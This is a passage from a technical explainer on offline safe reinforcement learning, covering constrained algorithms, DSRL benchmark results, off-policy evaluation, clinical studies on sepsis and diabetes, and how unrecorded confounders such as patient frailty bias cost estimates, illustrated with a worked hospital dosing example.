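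The score compared with the threshold depends on both the probability of harm and its delay. In the dose example, the high dose scores 0.30 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, so it would be classed as safe under a threshold of 0.5. Even a dose certain to cause injury would be classed as safe if the injury came 200 steps later. The hospital would need a much lower threshold, a discount factor closer to 1, or both.

### Reweighting the log

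The frequencies from the linear programme offer a way to avoid unfamiliar actions altogether. Let x_D(s, a) be how often each state and action occur in the log, and x(s, a) how often they would occur under a new policy. *COptiDICE* (2022) looks for the ratio between them, w = x/x_D. This is the stationary-distribution correction. In simplified form, the problem is to

maximise Σ x_D w r − α Σ x_D f(w), subject to Σ x_D w c ≤ (1 − γ)d

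The function f penalises ratios far from 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. As in the linear programme, some policy must be able to produce the new frequencies. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the version without a cost limit is convex and has strong duality under Slater's condition.

If half of the hospital's logged patients got each dose, a ratio of 0.4 for the high dose and 1.6 for the low dose turns the log into the one-in-five policy. The expected cost is then

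0.5 × 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.10

So unlike CPQ, this method can find the best random policy. It also can't recommend the triple dose, because multiplying a frequency of 0 by any ratio gives 0. In larger problems, though, a network has to estimate the ratios and a further step has to turn them into a policy, and both can introduce errors.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) takes a target reward and cost from the user. It has no critic, so it avoids bootstrapping errors, but it still depends on the log containing runs with rewards and costs similar to those targets.

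*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on how far the achieved reward falls short of the requested reward:

Cε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps, and C is an unspecified constant. α is the smallest share of logged runs, from any starting state, that achieve exactly the requested reward and cost. ε is the largest probability that the environment departs from its usual response. If the hospital requests a benefit of 10 with no toxicity, and the log has equal numbers of each dose, 35% of runs match the request. This is good coverage (α = 0.35), but ε is 0.30 because the high dose leads to toxicity 30% of the time. With six steps, the bound is about 52C, which is useful only if C is very small.

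The paper states the same bound for cost, but the inequality as printed limits how far the cost can fall below the target. A safety guarantee would have to limit how far the cost can rise above it.

The paper's method, RCDT, therefore adds critics to the transformer. It gives more weight to logged runs with high reward and low cost, encourages actions with a high predicted reward, and penalises predicted cost. Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, also uses its cost critics after training. They screen the policy's candidate actions, and the program picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that pass. This lets the user change the limit without retraining. But the same critics also guided the training, so if they underestimate an action's cost, the screening is likely to miss the error too.

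### Results on DSRL

Researchers compare these methods on DSRL, a benchmark introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its logs record reward and cost separately at every step. The 38 tasks come from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym (similar robot tasks with shorter episodes) and MetaDrive. An agent trains only on the log, and the researchers then run it in the simulator to measure its true reward and cost. They report

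normalised reward = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C/limit

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards in the log. A policy can score below 0 or above 1. A policy that stays within the cost limit may be unable to score 1, because the run with reward R_max may have exceeded that limit. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual protocol, which tests every method at three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Papers often report only the average normalised cost (cost divided by the limit) over the three limits, which can hide a violation. In Safety-Gymnasium, an agent that always has a cost of 30 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which is below 1,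 so the agent counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared RCDT with nine other methods on 34 tasks. The table gives average normalised reward / cost for eight of the ten, with a count of the tasks on which each method's cost was above the limit:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks over the limit |
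|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the whole log | 0.55 / 3.40 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 27 |
| Imitating only safe runs | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 6 |
| CPQ | 0.21 / 1.70 | 0.33 / 1.15 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 14 |
| COptiDICE | 0.45 / 2.91 | 0.54 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 26 |
| CDT | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 11 |
| FISOR | 0.42 / 3.81 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 6 |
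| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 4 |
| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 5 |

COptiDICE has an explicit cost limit but exceeded it almost as often as plain imitation did. CPQ stayed far below the limit in MetaDrive, where a car can easily avoid collisions by barely moving, but its average reward there was lower than that of the worst runs in the logs. FISOR had almost no cost in two of the simulators, but on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks its cost was between 10 and 18 times the limit.

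The newer methods did better. RCDT had the highest average reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on average, but it exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks. TraC, which learns to imitate desirable runs and avoid undesirable ones, exceeded it on 4. Simply imitating the safe runs also did fairly well, exceeding the limit on 6 tasks, so a new method should have to beat that baseline before anybody uses it.

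Results for the same method can differ between papers, so they don't combine well. On a task where a four-legged robot runs along a corridor, FISOR has a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0 in this comparison, but 0.71 and 2.31 in results from Tao and colleagues. In their own nine-task comparison, FASP stayed within the limit every time, with an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. CDT had a slightly higher average reward, 0.74, but its average cost was 1.11. Most recently, in a preprint of 30 September 2026, Hu and colleagues claim that QPT consistently outperforms strong earlier methods across all 38 tasks.

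Tao and colleagues also measured the price of caution. Lowering FASP's threshold makes it treat more of the logged actions as unsafe. These are the results for three tasks, as normalised reward / cost:

| Threshold (steps of warning) | 0.95 (1) | 0.75 (6) | 0.50 (14) | 0.30 (24) | 0.10 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.00 |
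| Point robot reaching goals | 0.97 / 4.50 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 1.21 / 2.66 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

At the lowest threshold, the ant had no cost and no reward. The best threshold also differs between tasks, since 0.75 was enough for the car but the other two robots needed 0.50. Tao and colleagues could learn this by running each policy in the simulator, but a hospital would have to choose the threshold from its log, without seeing the true costs of the resulting policies.

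The costs in DSRL are immediate, as they are in the benchmarks for agents that learn by trial and error, so these results are weak evidence about delayed penalties.

### Estimating a policy's cost before anyone uses it

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would cost from a log that another policy produced. One method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a cost critic for a policy that no longer changes. It starts with estimates of 0 and repeatedly fits a network to the targets

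c + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_C(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions the new policy might take next. After enough rounds, the hospital averages the estimates over its patients' starting states and the policy's choices. As in temporal-difference learning, each round passes a late cost back by only one step.

Xu and colleagues describe an earlier offline method that checks the constraints with fitted Q-evaluation, but they object that it assumes the behaviour policy explored enough, which is rarely true of real logs. If the new policy gives the triple dose and the logs contain no examples of it, fitted Q-evaluation has to extrapolate the risk, as the critic did in training. A second network trained on different patients would reveal some errors, but its data would not include the triple dose either.

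Importance weighting doesn't need a critic. It gives each logged patient a weight, which is the product over all decisions of

π(a | s)/π_β(a | s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the hospital wants to evaluate the one-in-five policy from a log in which half of the patients got each dose. The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a high-dose patient and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a low-dose patient. If 150 of the 500 high-dose patients and 25 of the 500 low-dose patients suffered toxicity, the estimated cost is

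(150 × 0.4 + 25 × 1.6)/1,000 = 0.10

This is correct, and the hospital never had to predict an outcome. The trouble begins when each patient needs many decisions. Suppose the doctors choose between the same two doses at every step, with equal probability, and the new policy always gives the high dose one time in five. The average squared ratio for a single step is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.36

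The average weight is always 1, so after T independent decisions the variance of the weights is 1.36ᵀ − 1. The effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1.36ᵀ. This is roughly how many patients treated under the new policy would be as informative as the logged data.

| Decisions per patient | Variance of the weights | Effective sample size from 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 735 |
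| 5 | 3.7 | 215 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 46 |
| 20 | 468 | 2 |

With 20 decisions, the median weight is about 0.01, while a few patients have weights in the hundreds or more. If none of those few was injured, the estimated cost will be far too low. Underestimating the cost is worse for a safety check than overestimating it, and it is also more common, because most logs contain too few patients with very large weights.

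A policy that always gives the low dose is even harder to evaluate. Only patients who got the low dose every time have a weight above 0, and after ten decisions that is about one patient in a thousand. The ratios in COptiDICE avoid the long product because each one applies to a single state and action. But the state must include everything relevant about the past, and a network has to estimate the ratios.

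Doctors also don't record the probabilities behind their decisions, so the hospital has to estimate π_β, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the log omits the reasons for those decisions. The high-confidence test for language models avoids these problems because a developer can collect fresh replies from the new model, whereas a hospital would have to treat patients under the new policy to get equivalent data.

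### Sepsis and ventilation: inferring the limit from doctors

Clinical studies face a further difficulty because medical records contain no ready-made cost signal. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) infer one from what doctors did, using records of patients with sepsis and of patients on mechanical ventilators.

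Part of their motivation was an earlier reinforcement learning policy for sepsis, trained with an algorithm called DDPG. It recommended vasopressor doses that doctors rarely give:

| Share of recommendations | Doctors | DDPG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 µg per kg per minute | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Change in dose above 0.75 between two steps | 2.45% | 21.00% |

This is what distribution shift would produce, although the figures alone don't prove that it was the cause.

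The Constraint Transformer method trains a model of how patients respond and uses it to generate treatment sequences that may break the doctors' unwritten rules. A second network learns to give these sequences a high cost and the doctors' own sequences a low one. It takes the whole treatment history as input, because doctors often give different doses to patients whose current measurements are the same. Finally, an existing constrained method trains a policy with the learned cost.

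Fang and colleagues report that the resulting policy never recommended a dose they class as too high or a change they class as too sudden. The policy is stricter than the doctors, who sometimes gave such doses, and some of those patients may have needed them. The learned cost also can't reveal a harm that doctors routinely cause, because its standard is based on the doctors' own decisions. A dose that causes an injury weeks later would therefore look acceptable if nobody has connected the two.

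The evaluation used equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, and ranked them by how close the policy's dose was to the doctor's. The score is the share of survivors in the closer half. The method improved on DDPG by 8.85% on this score, but no patient received treatment chosen by the policy.

A bad policy can do well on this score. Suppose 80 of 100 survivors got no vasopressor, compared with 30 of 100 patients who died, because the survivors were less ill at the start. A policy that never recommends the drug matches the doctors exactly for those 110 patients, 80 of whom survived. It would score about 0.73, far above the 0.5 expected by chance, although it would leave the sickest patients untreated.

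### Diabetes: fixed rules and rare treatments

In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) worked with records of type 2 diabetes and sepsis. Diabetes guidelines rule out certain treatments, so the team set the limit on violations to 0 and enforced it when the policy made its recommendation. This needs no cost critic, but it protects patients only from harms that the guidelines cover.

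To deal with distribution shift, they used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log. This method also tends to favour the treatments doctors prescribe most often, even if others work better, so they resampled the log to make rare treatments appear more often.

Suppose 900 patients in the hospital's log got the low dose and 100 got the high dose. Resampling could produce 500 of each. The toxicity rate after each dose would stay about the same, whereas copying injured patients instead would raise it. But the rate in the whole log would rise from 7.5% to 17.5%, so the hospital can't validly compare that figure with its budget. Copying patients also adds no information, so the high-dose estimate still depends on about 30 injuries.

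Nambiar and colleagues judged the policies by off-policy evaluation and by their agreement with clinical practice. They report better expected health outcomes than under standard care or conservative Q-learning without resampling. This evidence is retrospective, so again no patient was treated according to the policies.

### Kidney damage, guarded learning and sedation

Drugs that can damage the kidneys are similar to the dose example. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues of such drugs in critical care. The study builds the predicted risk of eight harmful outcomes, including acute kidney injury and septic shock, into the learning objective, and uses several offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning. Songserm and colleagues credit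 the method with preventing harmful decisions, but they mention no patients treated according to its recommendations. Records can show that a policy recommends something other than a harmful decision, but this is weaker evidence than showing that it prevents one.

They also summarise a method from Yan and colleagues' *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025). It learns a model of how patients respond, and constrains both single actions and the states a course of treatment passes through. The constraint on states is needed because a series of familiar decisions can lead to an unfamiliar state. If doctors choose the high dose half of the time, independently at each of ten steps, a high dose is never unusual in itself. But only about one patient in a thousand gets ten in a row, so the log contains almost no data on what happens next. The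 method aims to let the policy improve on doctors' short-term choices while keeping patients in states doctors know. Songserm and colleagues mention no patients treated by this method either.

Another recent study, *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, trained an offline agent to dose two sedatives for elderly burn patients. It reports no violations of its hard safety limits and better control of blood pressure and inflammation, but calls for a randomised trial with clinicians in the loop to test whether the method is safe and effective in practice. Such a trial would measure the policy together with the clinicians who can overrule it, so a low injury rate would not show that the policy is safe without them.

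## What if the log hides why decisions were made?

Suppose that half of the hospital's patients are frail. The doctors notice frailty at the bedside and prescribe accordingly, but they don't record it.

| Patients | Toxicity after high dose | Toxicity after low dose | Share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 0.58 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Robust | 0.02 | 0.01 | 90% |
| All | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50% |

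The true risks for patients in general are the same as before. Of the 1,000 logged patients, 500 got the high dose, and only 50 of those were frail. About 29 of the frail patients and 9 of the robust ones suffered toxicity, so the logged rate is 38/500 = 0.076. The low dose went to 450 frail and 50 robust patients. About 41 of these 500 suffered toxicity, a rate of 0.082.

The high dose now looks safer and more beneficial. An agent that learns from this log would give everyone the high dose and predict that toxicity would stay within the budget of 0.10, but 30% of patients would suffer toxicity. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) describes the same problem for a self-driving car that learns from traffic cameras. If tired drivers go slowly and crash more often, and the cameras can't detect tiredness, fast driving looks safe.

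The safeguards against distribution shift don't help, because both doses are common in the log. Staying close to recorded practice doesn't help either, because the behaviour policy looks like a coin toss between the two doses in this log. A policy that really tossed a coin would match the log perfectly but injure 17.5% of patients, while the doctors injure 7.9% with the same number of high doses.

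### Why more data doesn't help

With 500 high-dose patients, a 95% confidence interval for the toxicity rate runs from about 0.053 to 0.099, and with 50,000 it runs from 0.074 to 0.078. The interval narrows around the wrong rate because the same doctors chose the dose for every new patient in the same way.

The log violates a condition called sequential ignorability. At every step, given the recorded history, the choice of action must be independent of what would happen later under each possible sequence of actions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that most off-policy evaluation methods rely on this condition, often implicitly.

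About 300 of the 1,000 patients would suffer toxicity on the high dose. The doctors gave it to 38 of them (13%), but to 462 of the other 700 (66%). Under sequential ignorability, the two percentages would be equal. The hospital can't make this comparison itself, because it can't observe how the patients who didn't get the high dose would have responded to it.

If the doctors had recorded frailty, the hospital could estimate the risk separately for frail and robust patients and then weight each group by its share of all patients:

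high dose: 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.30

low dose: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05

This works because, among equally frail patients, the doctors' choice no longer depends on the patient's risk. But it works only if the hospital recorded everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Namkoong and colleagues note that doctors also rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, and little of this ends up in the records in a usable form.

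Recording frailty also makes a better policy possible. The hospital could give the high dose to every robust patient and to 18% of the frail ones, which uses the whole budget and raises the average benefit to about 8.4. If frailty isn't recorded, the best policy still gives one patient in five the high dose, with a benefit of 6.8. The doctors' own practice has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.079, so a policy that ignores frailty can't match them even if its risk estimates are perfect.

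### How the error reaches a cost critic

Hidden confounding also biases a cost critic's regression on its Bellman targets. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, derive the correction this regression would need. Each logged target should have the weight

W = π_β(a | s)/π_β(a | s, u)

where u is the hidden factor. The numerator is how often the doctors chose the action for all patients in the recorded state s, and the denominator is how often they chose it for patients with that value of u. An ordinary critic gives every target a weight of 1.

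For the high dose, frail patients should have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and robust ones a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Frail patients make up a tenth of the high-dose group, so the corrected average is

0.1 × 5 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.30

The hospital can't calculate these weights without recording frailty.

When a patient needs several decisions, the bias in a late estimate passes back into earlier targets, and each earlier decision can add a bias of its own. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the actions have no effect. In hospital terms, suppose half of the patients will be injured whatever the treatment. At each step, the doctors give the high dose with probability 1/3 to these patients and 2/3 to the others. The injury rate is then 33% among patients with one high dose, 3% after five high doses in a row and 0.1% after ten, although 50% of all patients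 would be injured under any sequence of doses.

A lasting trait such as frailty also breaks the Markov property. In the log, 10% of patients in the state "has had the high dose" are frail. Under a policy that gives everyone the high dose, 50% would be frail, so the same recorded state would lead to different outcomes.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou avoid this second problem by assuming that confounders are memoryless, meaning that the hidden factor is drawn anew at each step and depends only on the current recorded state. A brief infection that only the doctor noticed might qualify, but lasting frailty doesn't unless each patient needs only one decision. The assumption is partly testable because it implies that the recorded states have the Markov property.

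Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, make a related assumption for tasks that never end. The new policy may change how often the agent visits a recorded state, but only by the same factor for every value of the hidden state. They state that a fixed trait of each patient satisfies this, but frailty doesn't if the hospital treats the same patients repeatedly. Always giving the high dose would multiply the toxicity rate by about 4.2 for frail patients (from 13.9% to 58%) but by 1.05 for robust patients (from 1.9% to 2%).

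### How strong would the hidden influence have to be?

Sensitivity analysis leaves the bias in place and asks how much hidden influence it would take to overturn a conclusion. Kallus and Zhou and Bruns-Smith and Zhou both use the marginal sensitivity model, which is stated in odds (a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p)):

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given s and u)/(odds of the action given s) ≤ Γ

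At Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence. At Γ = 2, it can at most double or halve the odds that the doctors choose a given dose. This limits the unknown weights:

π_β + (1 − π_β)/Γ ≤ W ≤ π_β + Γ(1 − π_β)

where π_β is the recorded share of the action. For the high dose π_β is 0.5, so no weight can exceed 0.5(1 + Γ). In the worst case, every injured patient has that weight, and the true toxicity rate is

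0.076 × 0.5(1 + Γ) = 0.038(1 + Γ)

This exceeds the budget once Γ is above about 1.63. At that value, doctors who give the high dose to half of their patients overall might give it to 38% of those with some hidden trait, which is not a strong influence. The formula holds up to a Γ of about 12. Beyond that, the bound grows more slowly because the weights must average 1.

| Γ | Possible toxicity, high dose | Possible toxicity, low dose |
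|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 1.5 | 0.063 to 0.095 | 0.068 to 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.057 to 0.114 | 0.062 to 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.051 to 0.152 | 0.055 to 0.164 |
| 9 | 0.042 to 0.380 | 0.046 to 0.410 |
| True rate | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The true Γ in this example is 9, because the odds of getting the high dose are 9 for a robust patient and 1 overall. The ranges for Γ = 9 contain both true rates, but they are too wide to be very useful. Once Γ exceeds 1.44, the hospital can't certify the low dose either, although its true risk is half the budget. So the analysis can show that a result is fragile, but here the hospital can't use it to determine which dose is safe.

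Someone also has to choose Γ, and they can't use the log to test the choice. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the common approach of comparing the hidden factor with a recorded one. If smoking has a Γ of 1.5 and a doctor doubts that any hidden factor is twice as strong, the doctor could justify a Γ of 3. In the dose example, this reasonable-sounding argument would give an upper limit of 0.152 for a dose with a risk of 0.30.

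Kallus and Zhou prove that their estimated bounds approach the correct ones as the log grows. The correct bounds are still an interval, so the remaining uncertainty is not a matter of sample size. In one small test, a random walk between two states, the bounds contained the true value once Γ reached 3, which was the actual strength of the confounding. (The paper prints the lower and upper limits on the inverse action probabilities the wrong way round, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the formula.)

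### A critic that allows for hidden reasons

Bruns-Smith and Zhou turn these limits into a training method. For a cost critic, the worst-case target can be written in terms of CVaR:

α × (average target) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of targets)

where α is the lower limit on W. For the high dose at Γ = 9, α is 0.556. The worst tenth of the patients includes all the injured ones, so its average is 0.76, and the target is

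0.556 × 0.076 + 0.444 × 0.76 ≈ 0.38

This is the same bound as in the table, so an ordinary cost critic that allows for a hidden confounder behaves partly like a tail critic, even though the budget still applies to the average.

Most of the paper is about rewards, where the worst case is a lower bound. It gives only brief instructions for upper bounds, which a cost critic needs. Following those instructions literally would mean dividing the costs of the worst tenth by 0.9 instead of 0.1. The bound would then be 0.08 instead of 0.38, and the high dose would appear to meet the budget.

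The method first estimates where the worst cases begin, and errors in that estimate can make the final result badly wrong. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that cancels most of the effect of these errors. In a simulation with 25 features and Γ = 15, the uncorrected method had a mean squared error of 433 and chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time. The correction reduced the mean squared error to 2.7, and the method almost never chose the wrong action.

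In a simplified linear model, the gap between the ordinary and the worst-case value grows only with the logarithm of Γ, but it grows faster with the number of steps. That growth is linear if the effects of past states fade, quadratic if they persist, and exponential if they get stronger. Delayed penalties need long horizons, so the number of steps may matter more for them than the strength of the confounding.

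### Two tests on sepsis

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the method to the MIMIC-III sepsis records, with 25 treatments and up to 11 steps. Death had a reward of −1 and discharge +1. The policy from ordinary offline learning had a clearly positive predicted value for most patients. When they allowed for a Γ of only 2, its average worst-case value became slightly negative, so the policy might do more harm than good. About 1,600 starting states had a worst-case value of −1 or lower, which corresponds to certain death.

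A policy trained for the worst case at Γ = 2 kept a positive average value, and only about 1,000 starting states had values of −1 or lower. It left more patients untreated, but it also gave more patients high doses of vasopressors. At Γ = 3, even the robust policy's values were mostly negative, with many below −1. No patient can do worse than −1, so those values must include errors from the fitted model. With more than two treatments, the bounds can also be looser than necessary. The study is good evidence that conclusions from these records are fragile, but it doesn't show that the robust policy would save lives, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say it is not meant as a medical analysis.

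Narrower assumptions give more useful bounds. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors influence only one decision, at a known step. In sepsis care, this might be the decision whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the sepsis diagnosis. After that, the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

They tested this in a simulator with 1,440 patient states and up to five steps, where they knew that giving antibiotics at once was better than waiting. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics at once to 69% of the patients with a good hidden outlook and to 31% of the others, so ordinary evaluation would exaggerate the benefit of antibiotics. The new bounds confirmed that giving them at once was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, just above the true value of 5. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides every patient's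 weight by Γ, confirmed this only up to 1.75.

These values aren't comparable with those in the table above. Namkoong and colleagues define Γ by comparing the odds for two values of the hidden factor, while the table compares the odds for one value with the overall odds. On their scale, the dose example has a Γ of 81, so its doctors rely on hidden information far more than the simulated doctors do.

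In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation picked the worse of two treatment plans with Γ = 2. The bounds correctly showed that the data could not support that choice. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions is harder, because the optimisation problem is no longer convex. If every decision is confounded and the worst cases are multiplied together, the bounds soon become useless. With two equally common doses and Γ = 1.5, a weight can be too low by a factor of 1.25 at each step, which compounds to a factor of about 9 after ten steps.

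### Two imperfect measures of frailty

Proximal methods can remove the bias without recording the hidden factor, if the log contains two suitable traces of it. Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier work for single decisions, which requires the following:

- The first proxy has no connection with the outcome, except through the hidden factor and the action.
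- The second proxy has no connection with the action, except through the hidden factor.
- The two proxies are independent of each other among people with the same value of the hidden factor.

Suppose the hospital has recorded whether each patient fell in the past year, and whether a physiotherapist found that they walk slowly. Each is true of 90% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones. These are the 500 high-dose patients in the log:

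| | Patients | Slow walkers | Suffered toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a fall | 90 | 45 | 27 |
| No fall | 410 | 45 | 11 |

The method looks for a score x for slow walkers and a score y for the others that add up to the right number of injuries in both rows:

45x + 45y = 27

45x + 365y = 11

The solution is x = 0.65 and y = −0.05. These scores (the bridge function) aren't risks, and one of them is negative. But half of all the hospital's patients walk slowly, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30, which is the true toxicity rate of the high dose. The hospital can calculate this without knowing who was frail. If it had adjusted only for slow walking, as if that were frailty, it would have estimated a risk of about 0.16.

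The estimate's standard error is roughly four times that of the biased one. Weak proxies make the estimate much less precise. If each proxy matched frailty in only 60% of patients, 43% of the high-dose patients with a fall would walk slowly, compared with 41% of those without one. The two equations would then be nearly identical, and a few chance injuries could change the scores completely. The independence conditions can also fail, for example if a fall injures a patient's hip and makes them walk slowly.

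Tennenholtz and colleagues draw proxies from the sequence of decisions itself, using observations from before and after the hidden state as two views of it. Their method inverts a table of how often each observation follows each earlier one, so the earlier observation must help to predict the later one. The method therefore fails if the hidden state is drawn anew at every step, but it suits hidden factors that last, such as frailty. Bruns-Smith and Zhou make almost the opposite assumption, that the hidden state is memoryless, so their method suits factors that come and go.

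Bennett and Kallus extend the approach to continuous measurements, with estimators that use data efficiently. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) suggests using the recorded history as the first proxy. The second can be something in the environment that correlates with the outcome but that the action can't affect. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) combine proxies for the reward with a learned model of how states change, so that an agent can plan as well as evaluate.

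### Chance as a source of evidence

An instrument is something that changes which action people take, affects the outcome only through that action, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. Suppose patients go to ward A or ward B depending on which has a free bed. Ward A prescribes as before, while ward B gives the high dose to 20% of frail patients and all robust ones. Per 1,000 patients, ward A gives 500 high doses and has 38 injuries, while ward B gives 600 and has 68. The 100 extra doses cause 30 extra injuries, or 0.30 per dose, which matches the true rate.

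This works because ward B gives additional high doses to equal numbers of frail and robust patients. If it gave the high dose to 30% of the frail patients and 90% of the robust ones, the 100 additional doses would cause 58 additional injuries. The estimate of 0.58 would be right for frail patients but far too high for patients in general. The method also fails if ward B has better nurses, because the ward would then affect toxicity directly. Bennett and Kallus cite work by Liao and colleagues that uses instruments to evaluate policies over many decisions.

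If the hospital randomises the dose, the random assignment serves as an instrument. As *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) notes, data from randomised experiments are free of hidden confounding. If the hospital gave the high dose to 20 patients chosen at random, about six would suffer toxicity. If the true risk were only 0.10, the probability of six or more cases would be about 1%. The results from these 20 patients would therefore be stronger evidence against the high dose than a confounded log of any size.

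But about ten of those patients would be frail, and their doctors would have good reason to refuse. The hospital could randomise only the patients whose doctors were undecided between the doses. That would be easier to defend, but the result would apply only to similar patients.

A confounded log can still help in planning an experiment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use their bounds to narrow down what an online learner has to explore. In their simulations, starting the learner from the uncorrected log was much worse than starting it with no data. Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to guide further research or a randomised trial, not to replace one.

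### Hidden confounders and cost limits together

Little published work seems to address hidden confounders in problems with a cost limit. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and two related papers on reward shaping, CMDP stands for "confounded Markov decision process" rather than the usual "constrained Markov decision process", and the goal is to maximise reward. One of the related papers, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), warns that logged decisions can reflect information the learner doesn't have, so learning from them directly can produce biased policies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) addresses safety and allows the behaviour policy to be unknown, but its problem statement includes no hidden confounder.

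Combining the two looks possible in principle. A constrained method could use the worst-case cost critic in place of the ordinary one, along with a worst-case reward critic. This would probably be more cautious than necessary, since the hidden factor that maximizes costs may not be the one that minimizes rewards. At a Γ of 2, neither dose would meet the hospital's budget. The hospital would then have to relax the budget, collect better data or leave the decision to its doctors, whose injury rate of 0.079 it can read directly from the log.

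### Logs from automated policies

This problem doesn't arise if a program made the decisions using only information in the log, because sequential ignorability then holds by design. Even if some of that information is missing, the log can still be enough if it records the probability with which the program chose each action. Bennett and Kallus cite a result by Chandak and colleagues that off-policy evaluation then works under very general confounding.

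Suppose a program had chosen the doses with the same probabilities as the doctors, and had stored those probabilities but not frailty. To evaluate the high dose, the hospital divides each injury under that dose by the dose's stored probability. The 29 injuries where the high dose had a probability of 0.1 count as 290, and the 9 where it had a probability of 0.9 count as 10, for a total of 300 injuries per 1,000 patients, or 0.30. This method requires some randomness in the program, because if it never gave frail patients the high dose, no weighting could recover their risk.

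Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated policies at technology companies depend on unlogged features, and that complex software can introduce confounding. A chatbot's log might omit a document the model retrieved, a hidden instruction, or a change of model version.

A language model that writes a reply on its own chooses each token from the text it has been given. If the log contains all of that text, the user's intent is not a confounder. Intent may affect how much harm follows, but it can influence the model's choice only through words in the log. Confounding returns if a developer shortens the conversation to a topic label before training a cost critic. The model may have answered cautiously because of a threatening remark that the label leaves out. Cautious answers will then seem to cause more harm than they do, because the model gave them to users who were more dangerous.

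Human editing can have a larger effect. Suppose 1,000 users ask for the same sensitive information and 100 of them intend to misuse it. Half of those 100 would cause harm if given a detailed answer, and no one else would. The model always drafts a detailed answer, but a moderator who can see each user's account history replaces it with a refusal for 90 of the 100. The log then contains 910 detailed answers and about five cases of harm, a rate of about 0.5%. Without the moderator, the rate would be 5%.

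The model's stored token probabilities can't correct this, because they describe how the model wrote each draft, not how the moderator decided which drafts to send. Storing the original drafts would at least show that the moderator had replaced 90 of them, but not how much harm those 90 would have done, because no user received them.
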